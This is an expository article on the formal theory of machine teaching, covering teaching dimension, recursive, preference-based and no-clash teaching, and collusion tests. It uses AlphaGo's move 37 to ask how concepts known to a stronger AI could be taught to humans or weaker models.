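# Formal limits on transferring concepts from a stronger learner to a weaker one

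## The question and the terms it needs

Teaching theory is the branch of computer science that studies how a party who knows a rule can teach it to one who does not, and what resources this takes. It differs from the theory of machine learning, where the learner works from whatever data are available rather than from examples chosen to teach it. Teaching theory has gained a practical use now that AI systems outperform every person at some tasks. Such a system may rely on concepts that its users lack, in which case the users, or a smaller AI model, become the learners. Formal results establish limits on which concepts they can be taught, and on how many examples or how long an explanation the teaching requires.

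The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that move 37 of the second game looked so odd that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

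Those odds do not show that move 37 was beyond human players, since Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same 1 in 10,000 for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played on the way to his only win. Move 37 is a case of machine-only knowledge if AlphaGo has a general rule for when a move of that kind works and human players do not. Been Kim (2023) made this claim in *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on understanding AI systems, saying that players could perhaps explain the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, but did not know how to generalize it.

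Human players have acquired some of the programs' knowledge in ten years of study. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched those of a program of AlphaGo's kind steeply more often since the program became public in 2017. But a player can match an opening move by memorizing it, and the gap in strength remains wide. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares Elo ratings, a measure of strength computed from wins and losses. No human has passed 3,900, and AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo, a leading program, two games to one in July 2026. However, Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points by the estimate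 in Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and had five hours a game against KataGo's 20 seconds a move.

So what would it take to convey the concept behind move 37? Showing people the move was plainly not enough.

### What machines know and people do not

Kim draws two overlapping circles, M for what machines know and H for what humans know. The region of interest is M − H, what machines know and humans don't. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) use the same picture for their attempt to teach a chess program's concepts to grandmasters. Kim's own example is a human concept, the Korean word *jeong*, which names an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. Kim defines it in a sentence or two but argues that a foreigner would have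 to learn a great deal about Korean culture to truly understand it.

How hard it is to teach people a concept outside H depends on why it is outside. They may be able to represent the concept but have never picked it out from the alternatives, in which case a few examples may be enough. Or they may have no way of representing it at all, in which case no number of examples will help. Learning theory has a few terms for distinguishing these cases.

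A *concept*, in this vocabulary, is a rule that assigns a label, usually 0 or 1, to every item in a domain. In Go the items could be pairs of a board position and a move, with label 1 for the good moves. A much smaller domain is easier to count with: 1,000 items in a row, numbered from 1, with a cut-off somewhere along the row. Items before the cut-off have label 0, and items from the cut-off onwards have label 1. Say that the teacher knows the cut-off to be 618. (Schut and colleagues define a concept differently, as a unit of knowledge that corresponds to a direction in the program's internal activity. The two definitions meet once someone sets a threshold, so that positions far enough along that direction get label 1.)

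The *concept class* is the set of concepts that a learner treats as possible. For the row of 1,000 items, it contains 1,001 cut-offs, including the one past the end that gives every item a 0. Without any restriction, there would be 2 to the power 1,000 ways to label the items, a 302-digit number. A learner that treated all of those labellings as possible would learn nothing about item 619 from the label of item 618, so its teacher would have to go through the whole row. Go has about 10 to the power 170 board configurations, which is too many for anyone to go through, so people can learn about Go from examples only because they rule out most labellings before the lesson starts.

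A concept is *consistent* with an example if it gives the item the same label as the example does. The cut-off 618 is consistent with "item 700 has label 1", but 800 is not. The *version space* is the set of concepts in the class that are consistent with every example so far. After the learner sees that item 500 has label 0 and item 700 has label 1, its version space contains the 200 cut-offs from 501 to 700.

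The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the richness of a whole class. It is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1, because a cut-off can give any single item either label, but with two items it can never put a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right. For straight boundaries in a plane it is 3. The larger the VC dimension, the more random examples a learner needs.

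### One cut-off, three prices

The number of examples needed to learn the cut-off depends on who picks them. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of picking examples for a cut-off on a continuous line, and the comparison applies with little change to the row of 1,000 items.

Suppose first that examples arrive at random, and that the learner places the cut-off at the lowest item it has seen with a 1. It will be wrong about ten or more items only if no draw has landed on any of the ten items from 618 to 627. A single draw misses all ten with probability 0.99, so *n* draws miss them with probability 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 37 per cent after 100 draws and 5 per cent after 300. In general, getting the error down to ε takes on the order of 1/ε draws, so an error of 0.001, which here means one item, takes on the order of 1,000. To be certain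 of the cut-off, the learner has to see both item 617 and item 618, which takes 1,500 draws on average.

A learner that can choose its own questions does far better. It asks about the middle item, discards the half of the row where the cut-off cannot be, and repeats with the rest. It never needs more than ten questions, because there are 1,001 possible cut-offs and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, while nine can distinguish only 512.

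A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, item 617 with label 0 and item 618 with label 1, because only one cut-off is consistent with both. With a million items, the teacher still needs two examples, while the learner who asks needs 20 questions and the learner who waits needs roughly a million draws. A set of examples that leaves only one possible answer is a *teaching set*, and the size of the smallest one is the basic quantity of the theory.

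These counts are all small theorems. They assume that the learner knows in advance that the rule is a cut-off, sees the items in the same order as the teacher, and discards every inconsistent concept without error. A weaker learner may violate any of these assumptions.

### Ways of being the weaker learner

A learner with a smaller concept class might represent cut-offs only at multiples of ten. No multiple of ten is consistent with both of the teacher's two perfect examples, so this learner's version space is empty. Its best concept is a cut-off at 620, which misclassifies items 618 and 619, and more examples will not improve on that.

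Another learner may have the whole class but lack the computation or memory to use it. If it can remember only the latest example, then after seeing item 617 and then item 618, it knows only that the cut-off is no higher than 618, which leaves 618 candidates. Similarly, a Go player might understand what AlphaGo was looking for but be unable to search far enough ahead to find it. Schut and colleagues name computing power, new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge as possible sources of superhuman ability, and they study only the last two. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2018 that models of teaching usually place no limit on the student's memory or computing power.

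Some learners are as powerful as the teacher but work from different features. Suppose the teacher ranks pebbles by weight and the learner ranks them by width. The two pebbles on either side of the teacher's cut-off might rank 200th and 900th by width, which would leave the learner with 700 candidate rules, all about the wrong property. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, analysed a version in which the teacher attends only to the relevant feature, but the learner does not know which of many features that is. Two examples with close values on the relevant feature can differ widely on others, and the learner may settle on one of those. With a single feature, the best first pair of examples lies right at the boundary. As the number of features grows without limit, the best pair moves out to the two extremes. Zhu compared this with how people teach. No human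 teacher started at the boundary in a task about whether objects are graspable, where the objects have a great many features, but 56 per cent did in a task with a single feature.

Different expectations can cause the same failure even when the two learners agree on features. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learner that has to find the slope of a line through the origin. A single point on the line is enough for a learner that only fits the data, but a learner that also favours small slopes will underestimate the slope from the same point.

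Game results do not show which of these weaknesses is responsible. Shin's need for two stones could come from a missing concept, too little search, or both. Each weakness needs a different remedy. A computer might supply extra search, and mismatched features need some kind of translation, but a learner that cannot represent a concept must itself change before it can acquire that concept.

### What counts as having taught something

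The strictest standard is exact identification, which leaves only the target concept in the version space. The pair 617 and 618 meets this standard.

An approximation is often enough. If the teacher shows item 612 with label 0 and item 622 with label 1, ten cut-offs remain possible, and any of them will mislabel at most five of the thousand items. An approximation may also be the best the learner can do. The learner confined to multiples of ten can never identify 618, but if it picks 620 it mislabels only two items, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

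A person can also become sure of an answer while learning almost nothing about the rule. Someone who finds out that item 650 has label 1 can prove that item 700 has label 1 too, but 650 possible cut-offs remain, and the same person could only guess at item 400. Move 37 seems to have produced this kind of conviction. After seeing the rest of the game, everyone was convinced that the move was good, but if Kim is right, they did not learn from it where else to play such a move. Conviction can have weaker grounds than proof. A user who accepts an answer because the system has been right before can be convinced and wrong. A test on items that the teacher never mentioned separates conviction from the other two outcomes.

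The difference matters in practice to people who oversee AI systems. Kim expects the behaviour nobody has prepared for to come from M − H. An overseer who has learned a system's concept, even roughly, can predict what the system will do in a new case and object in advance, whereas one who has only been persuaded needs a new argument each time. Kim also doubts that people will ever learn all of M, because it is too large and parts of it may be beyond human intelligence, so somebody has to choose what is worth learning. The evidence that such learning happens is still narrow. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping human ones, and extending that finding from Go to a field such as medicine is an inference.

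The first question about any particular concept is how many examples the learner needs, because teaching it is impractical if the number is in the trillions. That number depends on what the learner may assume about how the teacher chose the examples. It is meaningless if the learner cannot represent the concept, and it can be misleading if the teacher misunderstands the learner. Once these points are settled, the teacher can choose between examples, words and code, and then test the learner on new cases. If the learner fails, people can still try to train a strong system on a weak supervisor's labels, or check the strong system's answers one at a time without understanding how it reached them. The earlier steps rely mainly on theorems and the later ones on experiments, and no single theorem covers all the steps.

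## Counting the examples a concept needs

The smallest teaching set for the cut-off at 618 had two examples. The *teaching dimension* of any target concept, or TD, is the size of its smallest teaching set, which must be consistent with the target and with no other concept in the class. For a whole class, the hardest concept to teach determines the number:

TD(class) = the maximum, over all concepts *c* in the class, of the size of the smallest teaching set for *c*.

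Two pairs of researchers arrived at this idea independently. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called a teaching set a "key". Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced the name "teaching dimension". They require a teaching set to work for every learner whose answers are consistent with the examples, including one that picks a wrong concept whenever the examples still allow one. They require this to stop the teacher and learner from agreeing beforehand on a private code, such as item 5 standing for concept number 5 whatever its label. Such a code would make the counts trivially small, because the examples would no longer work as evidence.

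Two upper limits follow from the definition. Every other concept differs from the target on at least one item, so the teacher can rule out each one with a single example and never needs more than *N* − 1 examples for a class of *N* concepts. The TD is also never larger than the number of questions a learner would need to find the concept alone, because those questions and their answers form a teaching set.

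### Finding the smallest teaching set

An example helps by ruling out rivals, which are the concepts in the class other than the target. Suppose the target has six rivals and the domain has four items. With its correct label, item A rules out rivals 1, 2, 3 and 4. Item B rules out 1, 2 and 5, item C rules out 3, 4 and 6, and item D rules out 1 and 3. No single item rules out all six, but B and C together do, so the target's TD is 2.

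Goldman and Kearns proved that finding a smallest teaching set is equivalent to *set cover*, the problem of covering a collection of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. The objects are the rivals, and each item corresponds to the set of rivals it rules out. Set cover is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A greedy teacher quickly finds a set reasonably close to the smallest by picking, at each step, the item that rules out the most remaining rivals. In the example, it starts with A, which rules out four, and then adds both B and C to rule out rivals 5 and 6, so it uses three examples where two would do. Shinohara and Miyano showed that the greedy set is at most (ln *N* + 1) times as large as the smallest one, where *N* is the number of concepts. For the 1,001 cut-offs, that factor is about 8. For a class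 of 2 to the power 900 concepts, it is about 625. A target that needs two examples then gets a greedy limit of 1,249, which is worthless on a row of 1,000 items.

The greedy method also has to go through the concepts one by one, which is infeasible for a class as large as a neural network's. Goldman and Kearns asked whether the search could be hard even for a natural class with a compact description. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, found that it can. When each concept is the set of points on the correct side of two flat boundaries, even computing the length of the best lesson is NP-hard. Infinite classes can be harder still. Beros, Gao and Zilles (2016), in *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models*, proved that when a class is specified by a program that lists the members of each concept, no algorithm can always decide whether a concept's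 TD is at most a given number.

All of this difficulty falls on the teacher. A short lesson may exist for the concept behind move 37, but a program that has the concept might be unable to find it. That is an inference from worst-case theorems, though, and many concept classes are much easier.

### Easy classes and hard ones

Cut-offs are among the easiest concepts to teach. None needs more than two examples, and the two extreme ones need only one. Item 1 with label 1 shows that every item has label 1, and item 1,000 with label 0 shows that no item does.

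A rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on each of several features, such as safe ranges of temperature and pressure, describes a box. Goldman and Kearns proved that boxes with *d* features have a TD of 2 + 2*d*. The teacher shows two opposite corners with label 1, which the box must contain, and one item with label 0 just outside each of the 2*d* faces, which rules out any larger box. With ten features of 100 possible values each, 22 examples can identify one box among about 10³⁷.

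Irrelevant features hardly affect the number of examples needed if the rule is a conjunction, which requires certain yes-or-no features to have certain values. Say there are five features, and the rule is that the first must be 0 and the second and fifth must be 1. Goldman and Kearns teach it with two items that satisfy the rule, 01001 and 01111, and three that don't. The first two differ in the third and fourth features, so neither of those can matter. The other three, 11001, 00001 and 01000, each break one requirement. In general, a conjunction with *r* relevant features takes *r* + 2 examples however many irrelevant features there are, or *r* + 1 if there are none.

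At the other extreme is the class of all labellings of *n* items, where every concept needs all *n* examples.

The number of concepts in a class is a poor guide to how hard the class is to teach. If at most one of 1,000 machine parts is faulty, there are 1,001 concepts, as many as there were cut-offs. There is one for each part that might be faulty, and an empty concept for the case where none is. To teach that part 412 is faulty, the teacher shows part 412 with label 1. To teach that no part is faulty, the teacher has to show all 1,000 parts with label 0, because any part left out could be the faulty one. The TD is therefore 1,000, the highest possible for a class of this size, even though the concepts need just under two examples on average. If the empty concept is removed, the TD falls to 1. Goldman and Kearns proved that a class with the maximum TD always contains a concept whose removal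 has this effect. They considered it undesirable that such intuitively easy concepts are extremely hard to teach in their model.

Rules that are short to write down can also need many examples. Servedio also studied monotone formulas, which combine yes-or-no features using "and" and "or" but never "not". Some of these formulas need exponentially many examples even though their length is only polynomial in the number of features. For those, giving the learner the formula itself would take far less communication.

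### How much a few examples can carry

The definition of teaching dimension does not allow the teacher and the learner to agree on a private code. Another limit applies even if they have agreed on the best possible code, as long as they communicate only through labelled examples.

Suppose the teacher sends at most *k* examples from a domain of *n* items, and the learner's answer depends only on which examples arrive. Two different concepts must then have different sets of examples, or the learner would give the same answer for both. The teacher can choose *i* items in "*n* choose *i*" ways and label them in 2ⁱ ways. The number of concepts that the teacher can convey is therefore at most

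the sum, for *i* from 0 to *k*, of (*n* choose *i*) × 2ⁱ.

With ten examples from 1,000 items, this comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁶ concepts, or 88 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. An arbitrary labelling of the row takes 1,000 bits, so even with a perfect code the teacher would need at least 229 examples to be able to convey every labelling. The limit is looser if the order of the examples can also carry information, as Shinohara and Miyano's version of the argument allows. Each example in a sequence is one of 2*n* possibilities, so *k* examples can distinguish at most (2*n*) to the power *k* concepts. Ten ordered examples carry up to 110 bits, and the minimum for arbitrary labellings drops from 229 examples to 92.

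These figures are lower limits, and the number of examples actually needed can be much higher. One labelled example from the row can take 2,000 different forms, so by counting alone it could identify any of 1,001 concepts. Yet the cut-offs need two examples, and the empty concept in the class of machine parts needs 1,000. The gap comes from what the learner concludes from the examples, not from a shortage of information.

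The limit is also very weak in a large domain. Go has 10 to the power 170 board configurations and 361 points, so a labelled pair of position and move could in principle carry about 574 bits. Ten pairs could distinguish about 2 to the power 5,700 concepts. Ten examples cannot be shown by counting alone to be too few to convey the concept behind move 37, unless players must choose among more concepts than that.

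### Learners that make mistakes

The definition of TD also assumes that the learner checks every example against every concept without error. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) point out in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* that people and language models make mistakes in these checks. A learner might mistake 27 for a prime number and so keep "primes" as a candidate when it should have been ruled out. The opposite mistake is worse, because a learner that discards concepts at the first apparent conflict may permanently discard the right one. This is more likely in long lessons. If such a learner has an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting each check wrong, the chance that "no part is faulty" is still a candidate after its 1,000 examples is about 1 in 23,000.

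Telle and colleagues propose a learner that is more tolerant of errors. It counts how many examples each concept seems to fit and picks the concept with the highest count. The teacher then aims for a high probability that the learner's answer is approximately correct. In their simplest case there are two concepts and two items, and either item tells the concepts apart, so the TD is 1. But the learner gets 20 per cent of its checks wrong on the first item and 10 per cent on the second. The probability that teaching succeeds is 0.64 with the first item, 0.81 with the second and 0.89 with both. TD alone gives a teacher no reason to prefer the second item or to use both.

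They also ran an experiment with GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI. The concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 among the numbers up to 1,000. For each number and divisor, they first asked the model 20 times whether the divisor divides the number, and measured its error rate. Then they showed it numbers divisible by only one of the five, and asked it 100 times per number which divisor that was. In theory, each of these numbers is a perfect teaching set. When the model had low error rates on a number's individual checks, it chose the wrong divisor less than 10 per cent of the time, and often never. For other numbers, it was often wrong more than half the time, and for a few it was wrong every time.

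The question told the model what to look for, so the task required almost no search for a rule. The relationship was also weaker when each lesson used two numbers. The researchers chose a small model because stronger ones make hardly any mistakes on these checks. Still, the result fits the theory, in which a weak learner may do well with one teaching set and badly with another of the same size.

### Learners with a known algorithm

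So far the learner has kept a list of candidates. Most machine-learning programs instead compute a single answer by a fixed procedure, and a teacher who knows the procedure can choose examples to exploit it. For a learner that keeps a list, the TD of a cut-off on a continuous line is infinite, because infinitely many cut-offs lie between any two distinct points and no finite set of examples leaves just one candidate. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that puts its boundary as far as it can from the examples on either side, needs only two examples. The boundary falls at their midpoint, so the teacher places one example on each side of the target at equal distances.

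Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, worked out how many examples are needed to teach three common programs: ridge regression, SVMs and logistic regression. All three are linear, meaning that they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Ridge regression uses this sum to predict a number, while SVMs and logistic regression use it to predict a label. Each program looks for the list of weights, θ, that minimises its error on the examples plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ penalises large weights more heavily.

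Ridge regression with a single weight favours small slopes, like the learner in the previous section. Suppose the target slope is 2 and λ is 1. Given the point (2, 4), which lies on the target line, the program computes a slope of *xy*/(*x*² + λ) = 8/5, or 1.6. If the teacher gives it (2, 5) instead, it computes 10/5, or 2. Liu and Zhu proved that one example is enough for any number of weights, but the teacher has to exaggerate the value to cancel the learner's bias. They note that an attacker who wants to corrupt a program through its training data must do the same calculation.

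The two classifiers can need many more examples if the teacher requires exact weights. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero with strength λ‖θ‖, and the examples must balance it. In an SVM, an example stops having any effect once it is classified correctly by a large enough margin, so no example can pull towards θ more strongly than 1/‖θ‖. The teacher therefore needs at least λ‖θ‖² examples, and Liu and Zhu showed that this number, rounded up, is enough. In logistic regression, each example can contribute only about 0.28 times as much. The table gives the counts for boundaries through the origin, with an example where λ is 1 and the target weights are 3 and 4.

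| Learner | Examples for exact weights | With weights (3, 4) and λ = 1 | Examples for the boundary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | does not apply |
| SVM | λ‖θ‖², rounded up | 25 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | λ‖θ‖²/0.2785, rounded up | 90 | 1 |

Usually only the labels matter, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. The teacher can therefore aim for very small weights, which takes one example, or two if the boundary need not pass through the origin. In theory, this is enough however many features the classifier has, although the number of features does affect how many random examples a learner needs.

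This result is less impressive than it sounds because the two examples together contain at least as much information as the boundary they teach. The teacher may construct any items, and each example consists of a million numbers of unlimited precision. In ridge regression, the single example can even be a copy of the target weights. The counting limit imposes no restriction here because the domain is infinite. A teacher who has to choose from existing items, such as positions from real games, has much less freedom, and Liu and Zhu left that case aside. Their theorems also do not extend to deep neural networks, which are not linear.

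### Learners with prior beliefs

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each concept, called its prior, and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, described the teacher's task as choosing the examples that minimise

−log *p*(target | examples) + effort(examples).

The first term is zero when the learner is certain of the target and grows as the learner assigns the target a lower probability. The second term measures the effort the lesson requires.

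Teaching dimension is a special case. Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for all *N* concepts and rules out any concept that is inconsistent with an example. If *m* concepts remain, each has probability 1/*m*, so the first term is log₂ *m* bits. With a small penalty γ for each example, the total for a lesson is log₂ *m* plus γ times the number of examples. If even one rival concept remains, the total is at least one bit. If γ is at most 1/*N*, the total for a smallest teaching set is less than one bit, so the lesson that minimizes the total always rules out every rival with as few examples as possible.

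That stops being true when the penalty per example is higher. For the cut-off at 618, a learner who has seen no examples has 1,001 candidates, and identifying the right one takes 9.97 bits. Item 617 alone reduces this to 8.58 bits, and item 618 alone to 9.27, but the two together reduce it to zero. Teaching both is worthwhile as long as the penalty is less than about five bits per example. Above that, it is best to teach neither. Teaching only one is never the best choice, because almost all of the benefit comes from having both.

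The teaching effort can also reflect a weakness in the learner. Zhu considers a learner who has trouble telling similar items apart, so that a pair of examples takes effort *c* divided by the distance between them. On a continuous line, the best pair is then a distance *c* apart, instead of as close to the cut-off as possible. The wider gap makes the examples easier to tell apart, but leaves the learner uncertain where in the gap the cut-off lies.

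The learner's prior can make a large difference to the number of examples needed. With the machine parts, a learner who starts with equal probabilities will be only 50 per cent sure that no part is faulty after seeing 999 good ones. If the learner was 99 per cent sure from the start, the teacher may not need to show any. Both learners treat the examples as if nobody had selected them, but a learner who knows that a teacher chose them can also draw conclusions from the choice.

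## What the learner may assume about its teacher

Teaching that no part is faulty took all 1,000 examples because the learner ignored where the examples came from. If the learner knows that the teacher is trying to help, one example of a good part is enough, because a helpful teacher would have shown the faulty part if there were one. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) use this class in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* to argue that the teaching dimension does not always capture cooperation.

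With the same reasoning, a learner needs fewer examples to identify a conjunction. The rule that the first feature must be 0 and the second and fifth must be 1 took five examples, of which only 01001 and 01111 satisfied it. Zilles and colleagues expect most people to guess such a rule from two positive items. The two items agree on exactly three features, and a helpful teacher would have varied any feature that didn't matter. For a learner who thinks this way, two examples are enough for any conjunction, however many features there are. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that examples chosen for teaching work best when learners know that someone chose them for that purpose.

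How much the learner can conclude depends on how helpful the teacher is. Patrick Shafto and colleagues modelled this with two equations, which Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, set out as follows:

P_teacher(example | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | example)^α

P_learner(concept | example) ∝ P_teacher(example | concept) × P(concept)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger α means the teacher favours informative examples more strongly. The calculation starts with a teacher who picks true examples at random. Suppose all 1,001 concepts about the machine parts are equally likely, and the lesson consists of one good part. At first, the learner gives "no part is faulty" a probability of 0.1 per cent. If α is 2, a teacher who adapts to this learner will almost always show the faulty part when there is one. A learner who knows that will raise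 the probability to 50 per cent. As the two keep adapting to each other, the probability rises to 80, 96 and then 99.9 per cent. If α is 1, it never gets above about 0.2 per cent.

The inference fails if nobody chose the example. A learner who mistakes a random spot check for a lesson will conclude from one sound part that all 1,000 are sound.

### Private codes and a test for them

If the choice of examples can carry meaning, it can also carry a message unrelated to the evidence. Goldman and Kearns ruled out such private codes by requiring a teaching set to work for every consistent learner, but this also rules out the sensible inference about the machine parts. It is hard to allow that inference without also allowing codes. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) points out that all exact teaching could count as coding to some extent, since the learner decodes a set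 of examples into a concept.

In *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, Goldman and Mathias (1993) proposed a test that most later work has adopted, usually citing the 1996 journal version. A learner that settles on a concept after the teacher's lesson must keep that concept when shown further examples that fit it. More precisely, if T(*c*) is the lesson for concept *c*, the learner must answer *c* for every set of examples that includes T(*c*) and is consistent with *c*.

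A code might use part 5 to mean "part 412 is faulty" and part 9 to mean "part 700 is faulty". Parts 5 and 9 are good in both cases, so the outsider can add part 9 to the first lesson and part 5 to the second, which makes the two lessons identical. The code fails because the learner would have to give two different answers to the same lesson. The inference about the helpful teacher passes because if no part is faulty, the outsider can only add more good parts, and if one is faulty, the lesson already contains it.

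The test still allows teaching to learners with limited computing power. Goldman and Mathias proved that a teacher with unlimited computing power can teach an efficient learner any class that an efficient algorithm can identify by asking a rich enough set of questions about examples.

*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) still describes Goldman and Mathias's test as the most commonly accepted one, but there are alternatives. Zilles and colleagues suggested that a scheme is free of codes if it does not depend on how the items and concepts are numbered or on which label is called 0. One of their own schemes meets this condition but fails Goldman and Mathias's test. The teacher in that scheme shortens each lesson to a part that occurs in no other concept's lesson. On a row of three items, the lesson for the cut-off at item 2 is then just item 1 with label 0, and the lesson for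 the cut-off at item 3 is just item 3 with label 1. Both examples are true of both cut-offs, so an outsider can make the two lessons identical by adding to each the example it lacks. *Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026) analyses further alternatives.

### Layers and preferences

Zilles and colleagues also introduced *recursive teaching*, which does pass the test. The procedure finds the concepts with the smallest teaching sets and removes them from the class. It repeats this with the remaining concepts, which now have to be distinguished from fewer others, until the class is empty. The *recursive teaching dimension*, or RTD, is the size of the largest teaching set needed in any round. When several concepts fit the examples, the learner picks the one that the procedure removes last.

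In the machine parts example, the first layer contains the 1,000 concepts with a faulty part, each of which needs one example. The only concept left is "no part is faulty", which needs no examples because there are no other concepts to rule out. The teacher can show nothing or any good part. The RTD is therefore 1, compared with a TD of 1,000.

For the row of 1,000 items, the RTD is also 1. The two extreme cut-offs go first, which makes their neighbours the new extremes, and so on towards the middle. The cut-off at 618 goes in layer 384. By then no higher cut-off remains, so item 617 with label 0 is enough to identify the cut-off at 618.

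In *preference-based teaching*, a model from Gao and colleagues, the teacher and the learner agree on a preference order over the concepts. The learner then chooses the most preferred concept that fits the examples, so the teacher only has to rule out rivals that the learner does not rank below the target. If both rank "no part is faulty" above everything else, the machine-parts lesson again needs at most one example. The two-example lesson for conjunctions works if the learner prefers the rule with the most requirements. Every such scheme passes the test, because further true examples can eliminate only the target's rivals.

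Gao and colleagues proved that, in any finite class, teaching with the best preference order takes exactly as many examples as recursive teaching. In infinite classes it can take far fewer. On a continuous line, no cut-off has a finite teaching set, so recursive teaching cannot start. But if the learner prefers the highest cut-off that fits the examples, the teacher needs to show only the cut-off point itself, with label 1. For flat boundaries in a space with any number of dimensions, six examples are always enough with a suitable order, while the recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is infinite.

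### The cheapest scheme that passes

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) introduced *no-clash teaching*, which Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues extended in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (2022). Two concepts clash if each is consistent with the other's lesson. The teacher may assign lessons to concepts in any way that avoids clashes. The *no-clash teaching dimension*, or NCTD, is the size of the largest lesson under the best such assignment.

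For the machine parts, the teacher can show the faulty part if there is one and part 1 otherwise. No two concepts clash, because "no part is faulty" is inconsistent with every lesson that shows a faulty part, and no two concepts share a faulty part. The NCTD is 1 and not 0, because at 0 all the concepts would have the same empty lesson.

Fallat and colleagues proved that no scheme that passes Goldman and Mathias's test can have a lower worst-case count than the best scheme without clashes. If two concepts clash, an outsider can combine their lessons into one that is true of both, and the learner would have to answer with both concepts at once. A scheme that passes the test therefore has no clashes. Conversely, if a scheme has no clashes, the learner can look for a concept that fits all the examples and whose own lesson is among them. At most one concept meets both conditions, and adding true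 examples does not change which one, so avoiding clashes is equivalent to passing the test. The theorem applies to lessons that arrive as an unordered batch, not to sequences.

The freedom to assign lessons can reduce the number of examples needed further than any preference order could. One of Fallat and colleagues' classes has four concepts, each of which can be pictured as a ring of four lamps, numbered clockwise, with two neighbouring lamps lit. Each lamp is lit in two of the four concepts, so one example always leaves two candidates, and the TD and RTD are both 2. A no-clash teacher shows only the first lit lamp in clockwise order. Lamp 1 then means that lamps 1 and 2 are lit, and lamp 4 means that lamps 4 and 1 are lit. For a preference order to have the same effect, the learner would have to prefer 1–2 to 4–1, 4–1 to 3–4, 3–4 to 2–3, and 2–3 to 1–2, which is circular.

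No-clash teaching helps much less when the learner considers every labelling possible. With two items, one example is enough for each of the four labellings: the teacher gives the label of item 1 for 00 and 11, and the label of item 2 for 01 and 10. With 1,000 items, the teacher can split them into 500 pairs and give one example per pair. Fallat and colleagues proved that the teacher cannot do better than 500. If two labellings differ on only one item, at least one of their lessons must include that item. Every labelling has 1,000 such neighbours, so the lessons must contain at least 500 examples on average. Recursive teaching needs all 1,000, so no-clash teaching at best halves the number.

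The gap between RTD and NCTD can be much wider than a factor of two. In *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, Simon (2022) built concept classes from tournaments in which each pair of players meets once, with no draws. The items are the players, and each player has a concept that gives label 1 to that player and to everyone the player beat. To teach player 7's concept, the teacher shows item 7 with label 1. Player 12's concept fits this lesson only if 12 beat 7. Two concepts clash if each fits the other's lesson, which would require both players to have beaten each other. This is impossible, so the NCTD is 1.

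Recursive teaching does badly on these classes if the match results are random. Simon proved that in some large tournaments, every short list of results that a teacher might give fits at least two players, so no concept can be removed with a short lesson. The RTD of a class of *N* concepts then grows roughly as log₂ *N*. This is close to the maximum, since *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) showed that the RTD of a finite class never exceeds log₂ *N*. *Minimum Tournaments with the Strong Sₖ-Property and Implications for Teaching* (Simon, 2022) sharpened the lower limit. With about a million concepts, recursive teaching needs at least ten examples, compared with one for no-clash teaching. The same paper gave the first explicit construction, where player *x* beats player *y* if *x* − *y* is a square modulo a certain prime.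 The RTD guaranteed by this construction is about half as large.

These one-example lessons are suspicious because they come very close to the kind of private code that the test was supposed to exclude. Item 7 always stands for concept 7, and its label is always 1. In a random tournament, the labeled example itself rules out only about half of the concepts, and the learner rules out the rest by knowing that items name concepts. The lessons pass the test only because every match in the tournament has a winner.

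### What the two parties must share in advance

The lamp example has a similar problem. A teacher could instead show the first lit lamp in anticlockwise order. That teacher would use the same four lessons, but each would stand for a different concept. The learner cannot tell from the lesson which convention applies, so the teacher and learner must have agreed on one beforehand. Fallat and colleagues argue that this agreement could count as collusion, and they propose a stricter test that rules out any scheme whose lessons could also serve a different teacher. They proved that, for finite classes, recursive teaching needs the fewest examples of any scheme that passes this test. For a tournament class with a million concepts, the stricter test therefore raises the number of examples needed from one to at least ten.

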